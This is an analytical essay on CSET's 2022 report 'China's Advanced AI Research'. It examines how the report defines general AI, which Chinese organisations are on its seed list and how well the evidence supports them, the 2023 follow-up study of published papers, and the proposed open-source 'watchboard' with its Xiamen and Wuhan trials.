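# CSET's 2022 report "China's Advanced AI Research" and its account of Chinese work toward general AI

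## What is the report, and what does it mean by "general" AI?

*China's Advanced AI Research* is a report on Chinese work toward "general" AI, meaning artificial intelligence that can handle many kinds of task instead of one. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University research organisation that studies how new technologies affect security, published it in July 2022. Wm. C. Hannas, Huey-Meei Chang, Daniel Chou and Brian Fleeger wrote it to find out who in China is taking what steps toward general AI. They searched open sources, the publicly available information that analysts use as intelligence. They drew up a "seed list" of thirty entries for Chinese organisations and proposed a "watchboard", a system that would scan open sources for signs of progress and alert analysts.

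According to CSET, Hannas served in the CIA's Senior Intelligence Service as an executive expert for advanced technical projects, and also monitored Asian-language publications for the agency's Open Source Enterprise while teaching at Georgetown. Hannas has a doctorate in East Asian languages and linguistics, and that training shows in the report's opening chapter, a good part of which is about word order in a Chinese phrase.

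In mid-2022 the best-known large language model was GPT-3, which the American company OpenAI had released two years earlier. A large language model is a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers were improving these models mostly by scaling them up with more data, more computing power and more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. ChatGPT, which brought the technology to the general public, did not appear until November. "China's Advanced AI Research" therefore describes most AI of the day as limited to "niche areas", but cites GPT-3, already used in customer service, therapy and disinformation, as a sign that software was becoming more general.

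### The 2017 plan and the authors' earlier work

The background to the report is the New Generation AI Development Plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in July 2017 with targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030. The 2030 targets, as worded in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), are for China's AI to reach "world-leading levels" and for the country to become "the world's primary AI innovation center", with a core AI industry worth more than a trillion yuan. The State Council also wanted to build a "first-mover advantage", the lasting lead that a country may gain by developing a technology first.

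CSET's report takes that phrase to imply an ever-widening gap between China and everyone else, because AI that can produce better versions of itself would keep its owner ahead. *China's "New Generation" AI-Brain Project* (Hannas and Chang, 2021) had already offered this reading, as what the phrase suggested "to us". The State Council described no such mechanism. In the Chinese text of its *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), the phrase appears beside hopes for innovation and national strength. The Chinese term for general AI, 通用人工智能, occurs there once, in a box of research topics, attached to "data-driven" mathematical models and theory. The word for "brain-inspired" occurs about twenty times, by Hannas and Chang's count.

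The report's emphasis on the brain continues its authors' earlier work. *China AI-Brain Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2020) examined a Chinese effort to "merge" human and machine intelligence through three fields that the 2022 report also covers. Brain-inspired AI is modelled on the structure or workings of biological brains. Connectomics maps the connections between nerve cells or brain regions. A brain-computer interface (BCI) passes signals between a brain and a computer through electrodes on the scalp or inside the skull. Electrodes inside the skull give better signals but are more dangerous. Some of the hardware consists of neuromorphic chips, which imitate the structure or signalling of nerve cells. The 2020 team judged the Chinese effort genuine but found no sign that a breakthrough to human-level AI was near.

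In 2022 the authors kept these fields and added the one they had set aside, ordinary machine learning on big data, which they call the mainstream. Ten of the thirty entries on the report's list belong to this mainstream route, so the report covers more than China's alternatives to large models.

### Why the authors gave up "AGI"

The goal is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI) in English, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Hannas and colleagues think the term has "lost its operative value". Nearly every definition compares AI with humans, and so do the tests that researchers have proposed. In the Turing test, a computer must pass for a person in conversation; in the coffee test, it must make coffee in a stranger's home; and in the robot college student test, it must earn a degree.

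"China's Advanced AI Research" concedes that defining general AI by comparison with humans would be harmless if the comparison only covered the ability to solve problems in general. But it tends to include feeling, consciousness and morality too. Some researchers add that the AI must be embodied, meaning that it learns and acts through a body such as a robot. Developers who assume all this may aim for more than they need. Worse, from an intelligence analyst's point of view, they may ignore a rival who is building something powerful and quite unlike a person.

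"China's Advanced AI Research" replaces the term "artificial general intelligence" with "general AI", meaning broadly capable software that works autonomously in new situations, whether or not it resembles or equals human intelligence. The report finds support for this term in the Chinese 通用人工智能 (*tōngyòng réngōng zhìnéng*), where "general" comes before "artificial intelligence" and modifies the whole phrase, so the thing to make is AI that is general. In the English phrase, "general" modifies only "intelligence", which implies making an artificial version of the general intelligence humans already have. The report says China solved this problem "possibly without thinking about it". It adds that usage in hundreds of Chinese documents supports its reading, and that the transposed form 人工通用智能, which would match the English word order, is far less common.

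The documents should count for more here than the grammar, because word order rarely determines what people mean by a set phrase, though the authors don't give a count of the documents. They accept "artificial general intelligence" as a recognised translation, and their bilingual list of search keywords pairs the Chinese term with those English words. Their position was also new, since in 2020 Hannas and colleagues still explained "general" AI as human-equivalent AI.

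### Three definitions and five paths

The report borrows three definitions of intelligence that do not use humans as the standard. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who drew on more than seventy earlier definitions, say intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Pei Wang, an AGI researcher at Temple University, defines it as a system's capacity to adapt to its environment "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". Luke Muehlhauser defines it as "efficient cross-domain optimization", meaning getting results in many fields with few resources.

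Hannas and colleagues call these definitions compatible, and none of them mentions people, but they conflict in some cases. A program that won everywhere by brute force would do well by Legg and Hutter's definition and badly by Wang's, under which intelligence is what a system needs when it lacks the resources for brute force. Hannas and colleagues lean toward Wang's view in their comment on Muehlhauser, where they write that a system that "depends continuously on big data and overspecification is not intelligent". Taken strictly, that might disqualify much of the mainstream route they go on to survey. Perhaps the word "continuously" exempts a model that learns from its data once and then works without further training, but they don't discuss this.

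They then list five ways to build such a system, starting from a classification of AGI projects by the researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin. In plain terms, with an illustration of each:

- Write algorithms that emulate human behaviour. This is the majority view and the home of deep learning. A language model that learns from human writing how to produce more of it is the obvious case.
- Reverse-engineer a brain, on the assumption that intelligence will emerge from the copy. Researchers would image slices of brain tissue, trace every connection and run the result as software, which specialists call whole-brain emulation. By 2020, as Hannas and colleagues noted that year, scientists had mapped the 302 neurons of a roundworm and some 25,000 in a fly. A human brain has about 86 billion.
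- Simulate evolution. Start with a population of crude programs, keep the ones that do best, copy them with random changes, and repeat this fast enough to match the work that natural selection did over our whole past.
- Accept intelligence unlike ours. A system might run a port, a laboratory and a power grid by methods that no person could follow. It would still count, because it achieves a wide range of goals.
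- Join brains to machines. Someone with an implant might put a question to a computer and receive the answer without a keyboard or a screen. The authors treat the more ambitious versions, such as offloading part of one's thinking, as hypothetical.

Accepting intelligence unlike ours fits poorly with the rest because it broadens what counts as success more than it describes a way to build AI.

For its survey, "China's Advanced AI Research" groups the five paths into three routes: mainstream computational AI; brain-inspired AI, together with connectomics and whole-brain emulation; and BCIs, together with neuromorphic chips. Simulated evolution has no separate route. According to the report, most Chinese AI scientists support this division and state documents since 2016 underpin it. But the grouping is the report's own. In 2017, China's State Council listed eight areas of basic theory, including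 swarm intelligence and quantum computing, and put "brain-computer collaboration" under a broader heading on hybrid intelligence.

The routes also overlap. In the loosest sense the report distinguishes, all AI is brain-inspired, because intelligence first came from brains. Specialists also disagree about where the borders lie. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, does not count whole-brain emulation as AI, while the economist Robin Hanson regards it as the most important approach to AGI.

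### What the new name costs

As the authors intended, the change of name lets an analyst follow a brain-implant company or a brain-mapping laboratory without first deciding whether either will ever produce a human-like mind. It also makes the analyst less likely to miss a dangerous system that does not seem human.

The report uses "general AI" as a synonym for "advanced AI", which lowers the bar for what counts as general. Hannas and colleagues admit that there are no metrics of progress and no clear point at which "advanced" begins. By 2022 almost any laboratory with a large language model could truthfully say that it was working toward more broadly capable software, even if it had no plan to match human abilities.

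"China's Advanced AI Research" still explains the importance of a Chinese success partly by citing an "intelligence explosion", a scenario in which early success with advanced AI leads to runaway growth in machine intelligence. That would require something much stronger than a versatile language model. The report answers that broadly capable software would help China's government survive and project power whether or not it reached human level. That is a fair point, but it concerns a different danger. A long list of organisations pursuing general AI in the weak sense gives little reason to expect an intelligence explosion.

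"General" can have an even weaker sense. Fynn Heide, in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, a June 2023 post for the Centre for the Governance of AI, noted that translators also render 通用人工智能 as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". The EU's AI Act, as quoted in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025), uses that phrase for a kind of model already on the market, one capable of "competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". A definition from China's state-run *Economic Daily*, which Heide reproduces, is stricter and requires universality, autonomy, creativity and the capability to learn. This is close to the CSET report's meaning, and it also does not mention humans.

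CSET has since used both "general purpose AI" and "AGI." In January 2025, its translators chose "general purpose AI" for an interview with Zhu Songchun, who leads the state-backed Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. They cited the 2022 report for the view that Chinese writers usually mean broad capability by "general" AI, not likeness to human cognition. Yet the interview, Yuan (2025), *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, fits that view poorly. Zhu wants the "expression spaces" of general AI to be equivalent to those of humans, and he describes a test for it inspired by the developmental testing of infants. In a later report on Wuhan, CSET went back to "AGI" and defined it by human skills.

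The choice of translation can change what a company appears to be aiming for. In June 2021 the DAMO Academy, the research arm of the e-commerce company Alibaba, announced a model with a trillion parameters and, as Hannas and colleagues translate it, "a goal of becoming the world's leading AGI" model. The Chinese phrase translated as "AGI" is 通用性的人工智能, literally "AI with generality".

If Alibaba meant general-purpose AI, it was promising a product, a single model that writes advertisements, answers customers and sketches designs better than competing models do. Sales and scores on standard tests would show whether it had succeeded. If it meant general AI in the CSET report's sense, it was setting a research goal. The model would have to manage tasks its makers had not prepared it for, without human direction, and testing this would require giving it unfamiliar problems. If Alibaba meant AGI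 in the usual sense, it was announcing an attempt to equal people at most kinds of mental work, and a foreign government would have good reason to take notice.

The Chinese wording best fits the product reading. The report warns that "AGI," where the term is unavoidable, means only general AI. But the warning is in a section that the report says non-specialists can skip at the cost of some context, and anyone who skipped it would probably take Alibaba's entry in the strongest sense. That sense may be the right one. Five months after the June announcement, when the academy released a model with ten trillion parameters, Zhou Jingren, who headed one of its laboratories, spoke of improving it to "a level close to human beings" on the way to general AI. His remark is evidence of the larger ambition, but the June announcement alone is evidence only that the company wanted a versatile model.

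## Who does the report say is building general AI in China, and does its evidence show it?

Hannas and colleagues chose the organisations on their seed list by professional status, accomplishments, published research and declarations of intent, relying on Chinese websites they judged reliable. They don't say how much each criterion counted or whether an organisation had to meet all four. They left out foreign companies with laboratories in China, such as Microsoft and IBM, and warn that the list is not exhaustive.

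The entries are very uneven. They include Baidu and Huawei, but also Bohai University in Liaoning province, which is listed mostly because of one lecturer, Liu Kai. He teaches in its College of Education Science and chairs sessions of an annual Chinese conference on AGI.

### Large models

Hannas and colleagues call AI that relies on big data and heavy computing "the main focus of resources and attention" in China, as elsewhere. Six of the ten mainstream entries are companies: Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei, the online retailer JD.com and Horizon Robotics, which makes chips for smart vehicles.

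The report's main evidence for Baidu is ERNIE 3.0 Titan, a language model with 260 billion parameters. Baidu built it in 2021 with Pengcheng Lab, a research centre that the Guangdong and Shenzhen governments had set up. Developers pre-train such a model on a huge body of text with no particular task in view, then use fairly few labelled examples to adapt it to jobs such as answering questions or sorting documents. According to Hannas and colleagues, Titan achieved state-of-the-art scores on 60 language tasks, which they take as a sign that it could generalise. This generality was limited, since all the tasks involved language.

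Alibaba's M6 handles images as well as text, and its late-2021 version had ten trillion parameters. An endnote to the seed list likens parameters to the synapses between nerve cells, and an adult human brain has perhaps 100 to 500 trillion synapses. The comparison makes M6 sound closer to a brain than it was. Engineers can design a network to use only a small part of itself on any one input, and its total size is then a poor measure of its ability.

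The evidence behind some of the bolder entries is weak. For example, Huawei supposedly based a five-year investment plan on reaching general AI by 2030 and superintelligence after that. The source is the Chinese edition of a Korean newspaper, whose headline said Huawei would invest US$1.5 trillion in AI over five years, many times the company's revenue.

### Brain maps and chips

The neuroscientist Pu Muming is involved in four of the ten brain-inspired entries. He directs the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Center for Excellence in Brain Science and Intelligence Technology, an umbrella organisation for 39 research institutions. He also sits on the boards of centres in Beijing and Hefei, and Hannas and colleagues describe a Shanghai centre as part of his "local empire".

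Scientists in these centres map brains at several scales, from the wiring between single cells to the links between whole regions seen in scans. In 2018 Pu's umbrella centre founded a research park for brain-inspired AI in Shanghai, with a budget of 1.5 billion dollars. Its researchers use cloned monkeys to remove genetic differences as a source of variation between brains. Researchers at another listed institute, in Suzhou, cut a mammal's brain into very thin sections, image them and assemble the images into a three-dimensional model.

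A map of this kind shows which cells connect, but not what the connections compute or how to reproduce that computation in software. The Suzhou institute says it is working toward that step. Several of the centres also do medical research, for which brain maps are useful even if no one ever builds general AI from them.

Chips come closer to working technology. In an ordinary artificial neural network, every unit passes a number forward at each step. In a spiking network, a unit stays silent until its inputs add up to a threshold, then fires a pulse, much as a nerve cell does. This can save a lot of energy. Tianjic, a chip that Shi Luping's team at Tsinghua University announced in 2019, runs both kinds of network. Hannas and colleagues call it a platform for AGI, assuming that general AI will need both.

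Zhejiang University's Darwin Mouse, from 2020, joins 792 spiking chips into one computer. It can emulate about 120 million neurons, or about 150,000 per chip, and 100 billion synapses, using 350 to 500 watts. Its name comes from its neuron and synapse counts, which roughly match those of a mouse's brain. It doesn't reproduce the brain's wiring, because in 2020 nobody had a complete wiring diagram of a mouse's brain.

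The seed list groups both chips with the brain-computer interfaces, though neither is one, on the grounds that Chinese engineers are adapting such chips for use in interfaces. Some of the interface entries themselves have little visible connection to general AI. Ruijin Hospital in Shanghai, for example, founded its centre to treat depression and similar illnesses with implants. But NeuraMatrix, a company that came out of Tsinghua, says it wants to merge human and artificial intelligence. Hannas and colleagues contrast it with other Chinese interface projects, "whose spoken goal is to alleviate disability". If that is so, much of this part of the list fails the test of declared intent.

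### Who is on the wrong list?

According to CSET's *Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence*, the institute (BIGAI) is the only Chinese AI laboratory that openly pursues AGI and nothing else. The seed list places BIGAI under mainstream AI, but CSET's full 2023 study of the institute found that it had chosen not to pursue very large language models.

BIGAI's *About Us* calls its method "small data, big tasks" and traces it to cognitive science and developmental psychology. The usual method applies large amounts of data to small tasks. For example, a mainstream laboratory might show a network a million labelled photographs of cups so that it can find cups in other photographs. The kind of agent BIGAI wants would see a few cups and work out that a cup holds water, that a thirsty person might want one, and that a bowl would do instead.

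Zhu Songchun, the institute's director, came to this view after helping start the big-data trend he now opposes. BIGAI credits him with the first large annotated collection of images, the kind of resource that made modern image recognition possible. VnExpress' *‘I have to do it’* recounts that he wrote to his mentor David Mumford, "Just as I turned my back to big data, it exploded."

Hannas and colleagues list the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence as brain-inspired, although it made Wudao 2.0, a large model they themselves compare to GPT-3. They have some reason to, since the academy's founders wanted to combine neuroscience with information science and it also builds brain simulations. But anyone who used the mainstream list to follow China's large models would have missed Wudao 2.0, one of the best known.

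Bohai University is also among the big-data entries, although its link to general AI is mainly Pei Wang, who defines intelligence as coping with too little knowledge and too few resources. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation appears twice, once for making large models and once for developing brain-computer interfaces, so the 30 entries cover 29 organisations.

Hannas and colleagues knew that BIGAI was hard to classify. They list it under big data, but one endnote says its director favours "non-mainstream" approaches, and another says they put institutes with several lines of work under the "most descriptive" one. Big data hardly describes BIGAI best. The placement matters because they also present BIGAI's founding as formal proof that China has accepted a shift away from big data. One institute's programme can't show that, especially when their own survey finds that most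 of the money goes to big data work.

### What scientists and leaders said

Hannas and colleagues quote eleven scientists to show that China's research establishment wants general AI. Tan Tieniu, a computer-vision expert and former deputy head of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, called the leap from narrow to general AI an "inevitable trend" and a major challenge. Shi Luping, who worked on the Tianjic chip, thought it was "the best time" to develop general AI. Huang Tiejun, who heads the Beijing Academy of AI, went further and welcomed superintelligence. Two of the eleven, Ming Dong and Pan Gang, spoke of merging brains with computers and didn't mention general AI in the passages quoted.

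Most of them stood to gain from what they said. Shi markets his chip through a company. CSET reports that Zhu told high-level state bodies his project was as important as "two bombs, one satellite", the programmes that gave China nuclear weapons and its first satellite. As BIGAI's director, he wanted a thousand researchers, which gave him good reason to make such claims. In the January 2025 speech that Yuan reported, Zhu described the race for general AI as a struggle over the narrative as well as the technology.

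Zeng Yi is known for his work on AI safety, which may make him a better witness, but he also runs a centre for brain-inspired intelligence. He argued only that some general ability could make a system more robust in unexpected situations.

Statements like these are good evidence that general AI was a respectable goal in China and that scientists expected officials to like hearing about it, but poor evidence of how much work was under way or how well it was going. Decisions that commit resources are more convincing. For example, Horizon Robotics opened a "General AI Lab" in California, led by a deep-learning expert who had left Baidu because of AI's shortcomings, and advertised for researchers to build AGI.

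Xi Jinping's speeches show support for AI, but none of the passages that Hannas and colleagues quote from him mentions general AI. In 2016 he named connectomics as a scientific frontier that could help to treat brain disease and develop intelligent technology. In 2018 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, held a study session on AI, one of only three out of some seventy under Xi on a specific technology. One passage, from that session, repeats the opening of the 2017 AI plan almost item by item, from mobile internet and big data through brain science to autonomous control, so it adds little to the evidence of the plan itself.

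The plan is also weaker evidence than CSET suggests. Hannas and colleagues wrote in 2022 that China meant to gain its first-mover advantage "through general AI", and CSET repeated in 2023 that the plan describes general AI as a key to that advantage. But China's State Council wrote of a first-mover advantage in AI as a whole, without tying it to general AI. It mentioned general AI only once, under big-data intelligence and separately from brain-inspired computing. DigiChina's English version translates the phrase as "data-driven common AI data models", which few readers would recognise as general AI.

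Elsewhere in the document, the State Council sets ambitious goals, including machine learning that generalises strongly and hybrid human-machine systems whose learning and thinking approach or exceed the human level. DigiChina's *China’s Plan to ‘Lead’ in AI* sensibly found the plan full of "vagaries and grandiose ambitions" but also of "real signals".

The plan, the leaders and the scientists are also not independent sources. Tan lectured the Standing Committee of China's legislature on AI (*Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*, 2018). Xu Bo, another of the eleven, chaired the state's advisory committee on AI strategy. When the government uses the same language as these scientists, the scientists may have supplied it.

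### Two surveys

In 2018, Katja Grace and colleagues published a survey of researchers who had presented work at two leading machine-learning conferences. The median forecast for human-level machine intelligence was 28 years among Chinese respondents and 76 among Americans. Hannas and colleagues dismiss the dates as guesswork but take the gap seriously, arguing that people who expect something soon may work harder at it. That is plausible, but respondents were predicting when human-level AI would arrive anywhere, so a Chinese researcher could have given an early date because of what American companies were doing.

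In CSET's 2020 survey of Chinese AI researchers, 74 percent said that brain-inspired AI would lead to AGI, as did 83 percent of specialists in brain-inspired AI. The specialists were endorsing their own field, and Hannas and colleagues don't give the number of respondents. The specialists were more cautious about timing. They leaned toward more than ten years, while researchers in other kinds of AI split evenly between five to ten years and more than ten. Hannas and colleagues call the data "indeterminate" but conclude that Chinese scientists contemplate a fairly early arrival. Both surveys asked about human-level AI, which Hannas and colleagues had rejected as the standard.

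### How far are the companies "state-backed"?

Hannas and colleagues conclude that China is pursuing general AI with "state backing", and describe state involvement in Chinese AI as "ubiquitous". The Ministry of Science and Technology and the city of Beijing do sponsor BIGAI, but the state's role is less clear for the companies. Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, pointed out that China's technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the government set its targets. The 2017 plan gives companies the main role in choosing technical approaches, under a principle that DigiChina translates as "Market-Dominant".

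The state helped these companies. Baidu led a national engineering laboratory for deep learning and built Titan with a government-founded partner. Huawei developed its 200-billion-parameter model Pangu α with the same partner and Peking University. But a company can accept a public laboratory's help with a model it wanted to build anyway. Tencent, a games company, may have had a commercial reason to build Juewu, the game-playing program its research arm described as a "seed" of general AI. The term "state-backed" means that the government approved of such work and sometimes assisted, but it doesn't establish that officials chose the goal or could have redirected the money.

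### The 2023 follow-up

Scientists' statements are weak evidence on their own, so CSET next looked at what the scientists published. In *China's Cognitive AI Research* (2023), Hannas, Chang, Chou and the neuroscientist Max Riesenhuber searched for Chinese and English papers from 2018 to 2022 on a dozen subjects that they considered steps toward AGI, including memory, reasoning, embodiment and brain-inspired AI.

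The method has eight steps. The team drew up search terms in both languages, used them to search the internet and journal databases, and had experts discard papers that didn't fit. They searched again using details from the remaining papers, such as authors and funding codes. They then merged the results and sorted out variant names, assessed the content, identified the leading people and institutions, and judged where the field was heading.

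They scored the first papers they found to decide whose other work to look for. A paper earned two points if the expert thought it significant, and one point each for a highly ranked journal, national funding, many citations and many downloads. About a third of the papers earned the three points needed to count as "interesting". They then searched for other work by those papers' authors, which added about 130 papers, and further rounds brought the collection to 850.

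The team extracted some 1,760 Chinese authors from these papers, usually three per paper. Ten of them, including Gao Wen, Huang Tiejun, Xu Bo and Zeng Yi, had seven or more papers each. The 2022 report had quoted all four on general AI. Of 20 organisations from that report, apparently those on its mainstream and brain-inspired lists, 17 appeared in the collection. They averaged 25.2 papers each, compared with 3.9 for all Chinese institutions. CSET concluded that China's claims to be working toward AGI "are genuine and must be taken seriously".

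The papers show that many of the scientists who talked about general AI also published on related problems. But the comparison is partly circular as a check on the seed list, because the team also searched for work by top scientists CSET had already identified and looked through the websites of Chinese AI institutes. The Institute of Automation's 152 papers also raise the average considerably. The other sixteen organisations average about 17 papers each. Peking University had the most papers, 153, but has no entry of its own on the seed list.

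CSET also reports that five Beijing institutions account for 70 percent of the collection. That figure comes from adding their separate paper counts, which total 587, and dividing by the collection's 850 papers. A paper with authors at both Peking University and BIGAI would then count twice. Papers shared between institutions must be common, because 370 Chinese institutions averaging 3.9 papers each makes more than 1,400 credits for 850 papers. Beijing is clearly important, but the five institutions' true share is probably well below 70 percent.

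Experts chose the papers using their own judgment, which CSET acknowledges outsiders cannot reproduce, although they can inspect the collection. The team excluded thousands of papers on self-driving cars, drones, face recognition and other routine applications. That was reasonable for finding advanced work, but it means that the count of 850 papers doesn't measure what share of Chinese AI research was advanced.

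The team also didn't run the same search on any other country. Perception, reinforcement learning and pattern recognition are standard subjects in machine learning, and a similar search of American or British journals would surely find papers in the same categories. Without that comparison, the collection can't show that Chinese researchers were unusually intent on general AI.

It also tests the three routes very unequally. The team left most work on brain-computer interfaces to a separate study, for which they had found 4,078 papers by Chinese authors. Only a few of those papers focused specifically on AGI, which suggests that the interface entries were the weakest of the three groups in the seed list. Large language models were "not a specific focus" either, so in the follow-up the team looked least closely at the companies and laboratories that, by CSET's account, were receiving most of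 the resources.

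## How would the proposed monitoring system work, and was it built?

Hannas and colleagues concede that, considering motive, China is no more likely than half a dozen other countries to harm the United States with advanced AI. They still give ten reasons to monitor it. Some concern danger: China aims to lead the world in AI, it could export AI tools for political repression, and even a small chance of runaway AI justifies precautions. They also expect China to be slow to report an accident, as they say it was with COVID-19, and doubt that it would ever let foreigners inspect its AI for safety.

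Other reasons for the monitoring system are about competition. It would catch harmful transfers of American technology and let the government tell American companies what their Chinese rivals are doing. China already monitors foreign science through open sources. In a January 2021 summary, CSET traced the Chinese system to statutes from 1958 and put its staff at about 100,000. Chinese officials turn to open sources first, whereas American agencies mostly use them to support secret reporting. The Chinese staff cover all of science and also help acquire the technology they find, so their number is a poor guide to how many people the United States would need to monitor AI alone.

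Good data might also prevent panic and reveal chances to work with China on AI safety. The system might one day monitor every country, but one reason to start with China is that it is the subject most likely to attract funding in Washington, which is a political consideration rather than evidence of a threat.

### Would the leader stay ahead?

The first reason Hannas and colleagues give is the first-mover advantage. They argue that AI will become able to improve itself, so whoever has the best AI will keep pulling further ahead, and that China wants to be in that position. The United States would need to know early, because it might be unable to catch up later.

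"China's Advanced AI Research" described self-improvement as a forecast in 2022 and said that nobody knows whether advanced AI will arrive gradually or suddenly.

Even self-improving AI would not automatically give its owner a permanent lead. Suppose two countries each double their AI's ability every year, and one starts a year ahead. The absolute gap grows, but the follower still reaches each level one year after the leader. The lead becomes decisive if the doublings speed up until a year's delay means an enormous difference in ability, and the leader uses that difference to hold the follower back.

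"China's Advanced AI Research" ends by warning of China's "second mover advantage", its skill at spotting foreign inventions and putting them to use before the inventors do. That warning is hard to reconcile with the report's opening argument. If a follower can gain that much by copying the leader, the delay shortens and the gap need not widen. Copying might work only until AI improves faster than anyone can copy it, but then the argument depends on when that happens, which the report doesn't try to estimate.

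The claim that China seeks the lead has better support, at least for AI as a whole.

Early warning is useful only if someone can act on it. Hannas and colleagues recommend informing the authorities of an illegal technology transfer, but they don't say what to do about a sign that a Chinese laboratory is close to a breakthrough. The obvious response would be to speed up American work, which could start the kind of race they want to avoid. In the late 1950s many Americans wrongly believed there was a "missile gap", with the Soviet Union far ahead. Hannas and colleagues fear a similar mistake with AI, in which people take China's proclamations at face value and support a crash programme. They say this has nearly happened at least once, citing a private communication from Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director.

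Yet in their chapter on Chinese opinion they write that "overcaution can mean ceding to one's competitor" a lead that may be impossible to close. A government could heed both warnings by checking the facts first and moving fast if they warrant it. But a government that believes it can't regain a lost lead has a strong reason to act before the facts are in. Monitoring would reassure such a government only if analysts were as ready to report stalled Chinese programmes as new ones.

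### From database to alert

The system begins with a database of people and organisations. Hannas and colleagues started with their seed list and added Chinese speakers at AGI conferences since 2009, scientists at brain-inspired AI institutes, and people who had published Chinese journal papers that matched a few keywords. An analyst can use these records to map who works where, who writes with whom and who cites whom. Cleaning the data takes a lot of work because Chinese institutes often go by several names, and software that treated each name as a separate institute would split one institute's papers across several entries.

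To turn the database into a watchboard, the authors compiled three lists of things to look for. One covers general activity, such as "increased budgets", "procurement red flags" and an "uptick in non-human primate production and research". Another covers research topics, such as "semantic understanding of language" and "human chimera research". The third pairs English keywords with Chinese ones, and includes "causal reasoning", "lifelong learning" and "brain in a vat".

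Almost anything an institute does could match an indicator on these lists. AI safety research is an indicator, and so is the "disappearance" of important researchers. No indicator plainly describes failure, such as a cut budget or an abandoned project. Analysts using these lists would collect signs of progress but have no regular way to record a lack of it.

Some of the keywords would also have matched irrelevant material. "Architecture search", a method by which computers design neural networks, appears with the Chinese word for the architecture of buildings. The report expands "RSI" as "relative strength index", a tool for trading shares, but in this field it stands for recursive self-improvement. The report calls the lists a first attempt and invites experts to improve them.

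Software would regularly search the database, CSET's large collection of scholarly papers, the web and news feeds for the keywords. It would remove duplicates and send alerts to analysts who read Chinese. If a newspaper in Hubei province reported plans for a "general AI platform", an analyst would read the article, look up the partners in the database, see what they had published together and decide whether anyone in Washington needed to know. The plan also included occasional surveys of AI experts to help the software rank the most important items first.

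The watchboard could not measure how close China was to general AI. With nuclear weapons, analysts know the necessary steps and can measure them, for example by how much uranium a country has enriched and how far. In 2022 there was no agreement on what general AI was and no earlier case to learn from, so nobody could say which number mattered. Computing power was a candidate, and "China's Advanced AI Research" lists "concentrations of compute resources" among its indicators, but it sets no threshold for them. The watchboard was instead meant to show who was taking what steps, in the hope that numerical benchmarks would come later.

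"China's Advanced AI Research" proposed a team of eleven to run the system. Six would read Chinese: two to search the web, one to search commercial databases, one to check and enter data, and two to write and brief. The other five would be a database manager, a software engineer, an editor who also handled graphics, a project manager and someone to stay in touch with outside experts. One analyst would have a top-secret clearance to deal with intelligence agencies and closed congressional committees, but the unit itself would preferably be unclassified. The emphasis on Chinese fits the report's view that most of the valuable material never appears in English.

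### The Xiamen trial

Hannas and colleagues tested their methods on Xiamen University, where the AGI researcher Hugo de Garis had run an "artificial brain" project from 2008 with about twenty people. The project ended around the time he retired, and Seth Baum, who surveys AGI projects worldwide, dropped it from his list in 2017. In 2021 the CSET team searched their database and the web to see whether the work had resumed.

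They found a new AI institute that studied machine vision, pattern recognition and cognitive science, which they call "AGI precursors". One of its professors had said the key to AGI was solving "catastrophic forgetting", the tendency of a neural network to lose old skills as it learns new ones. Ben Goertzel, whose classification of AGI projects the authors had used, was a visiting professor. Five members of de Garis's team still worked at the university, and papers on AGI themes kept appearing. Xiamen researchers had also written 93 papers with Tencent, 46 with Huawei and smaller numbers with Baidu, Alibaba and the Institute of Automation.

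"China's Advanced AI Research" acknowledges that none of this amounted to a "hot" AGI programme, but calls that "likely a distinction without a difference". It counts the case as a success because it finds "ample evidence" that Xiamen was moving back toward AGI research.

It's hard to see what finding would have changed the authors' minds, since an active programme would have proved their point and the lack of one made no difference. Many large computer science departments study vision and pattern recognition, and many work with Tencent or Huawei. The authors acknowledge that the joint papers show only that the networks exist, and the papers could be about anything from payment fraud to photo editing.

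For a fair test, the authors needed to first define an AGI programme, for example as a funded project with that aim and a named team. They could then have run the same searches on several similar universities that nobody suspected. If those searches had found just as many "precursors", the ones at Xiamen would have been very weak evidence of such a programme. The evidence does support the smaller claim that a few people at Xiamen had a lasting interest in AGI. One of them, Jiang Min, published with Goertzel.

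### The Wuhan miss

The other trial looked at a development that Hannas and colleagues had missed, Wuhan's rise in AI. They went back over their data for signs they should have noticed. In May 2021 an AI computing centre opened in the city, and the Institute of Automation, Huawei and a local development zone announced plans for a "Wuhan General Artificial Intelligence Platform". By July the institute had presented Zidong Taichu, a model for images, text and sound that used Huawei technology.

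Wuhan University's School of Information Management ranked second among Chinese organisations by number of AI papers in Chinese journals in 2020, with 1,249 papers. Two other Wuhan universities were in the top twenty. But the school had ranked first in 2015, so the ranking shows no sudden rise. Renmin University in Beijing had climbed from 80th to seventh, and judged by its rise, it deserved more attention.

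A school of information management is also an unlikely place for AGI research. Such schools mostly study how people organise and find documents and data, and a paper on using machine learning to sort library records could easily count as AI. The school had almost 500 more papers than the whole of Zhejiang University, which is more likely to reflect a very broad search or a mistake in assigning papers than a hidden centre of AGI research.

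In 2020 the authors compiled 118 grants that China's National Natural Science Foundation had made in 2018 and 2019 for brain-inspired AI, connectomics and brain-computer interfaces. These totalled about $13.7 million, or roughly $116,000 each. The authors excluded two other grants as outliers. Luo Qingming received $10.2 million for a system to map whole brains, and Li Pengcheng received $2.8 million to make images of brain connections. Both were at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan. The two grants totalled about $13.0 million, nearly as much as the other 118 combined. If both count as connectomics, that field's share of the money rises from 39 percent to 69 percent.

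Leaving out two huge grants is sensible when describing a typical grant, but it is a serious mistake in a warning system, because analysts should look first at unusual concentrations of money. Still, the grants paid for brain imaging, and the data were incomplete. The grants would have led an analyst to Luo's laboratory, not to the computing centre or the large model that the authors regretted missing.

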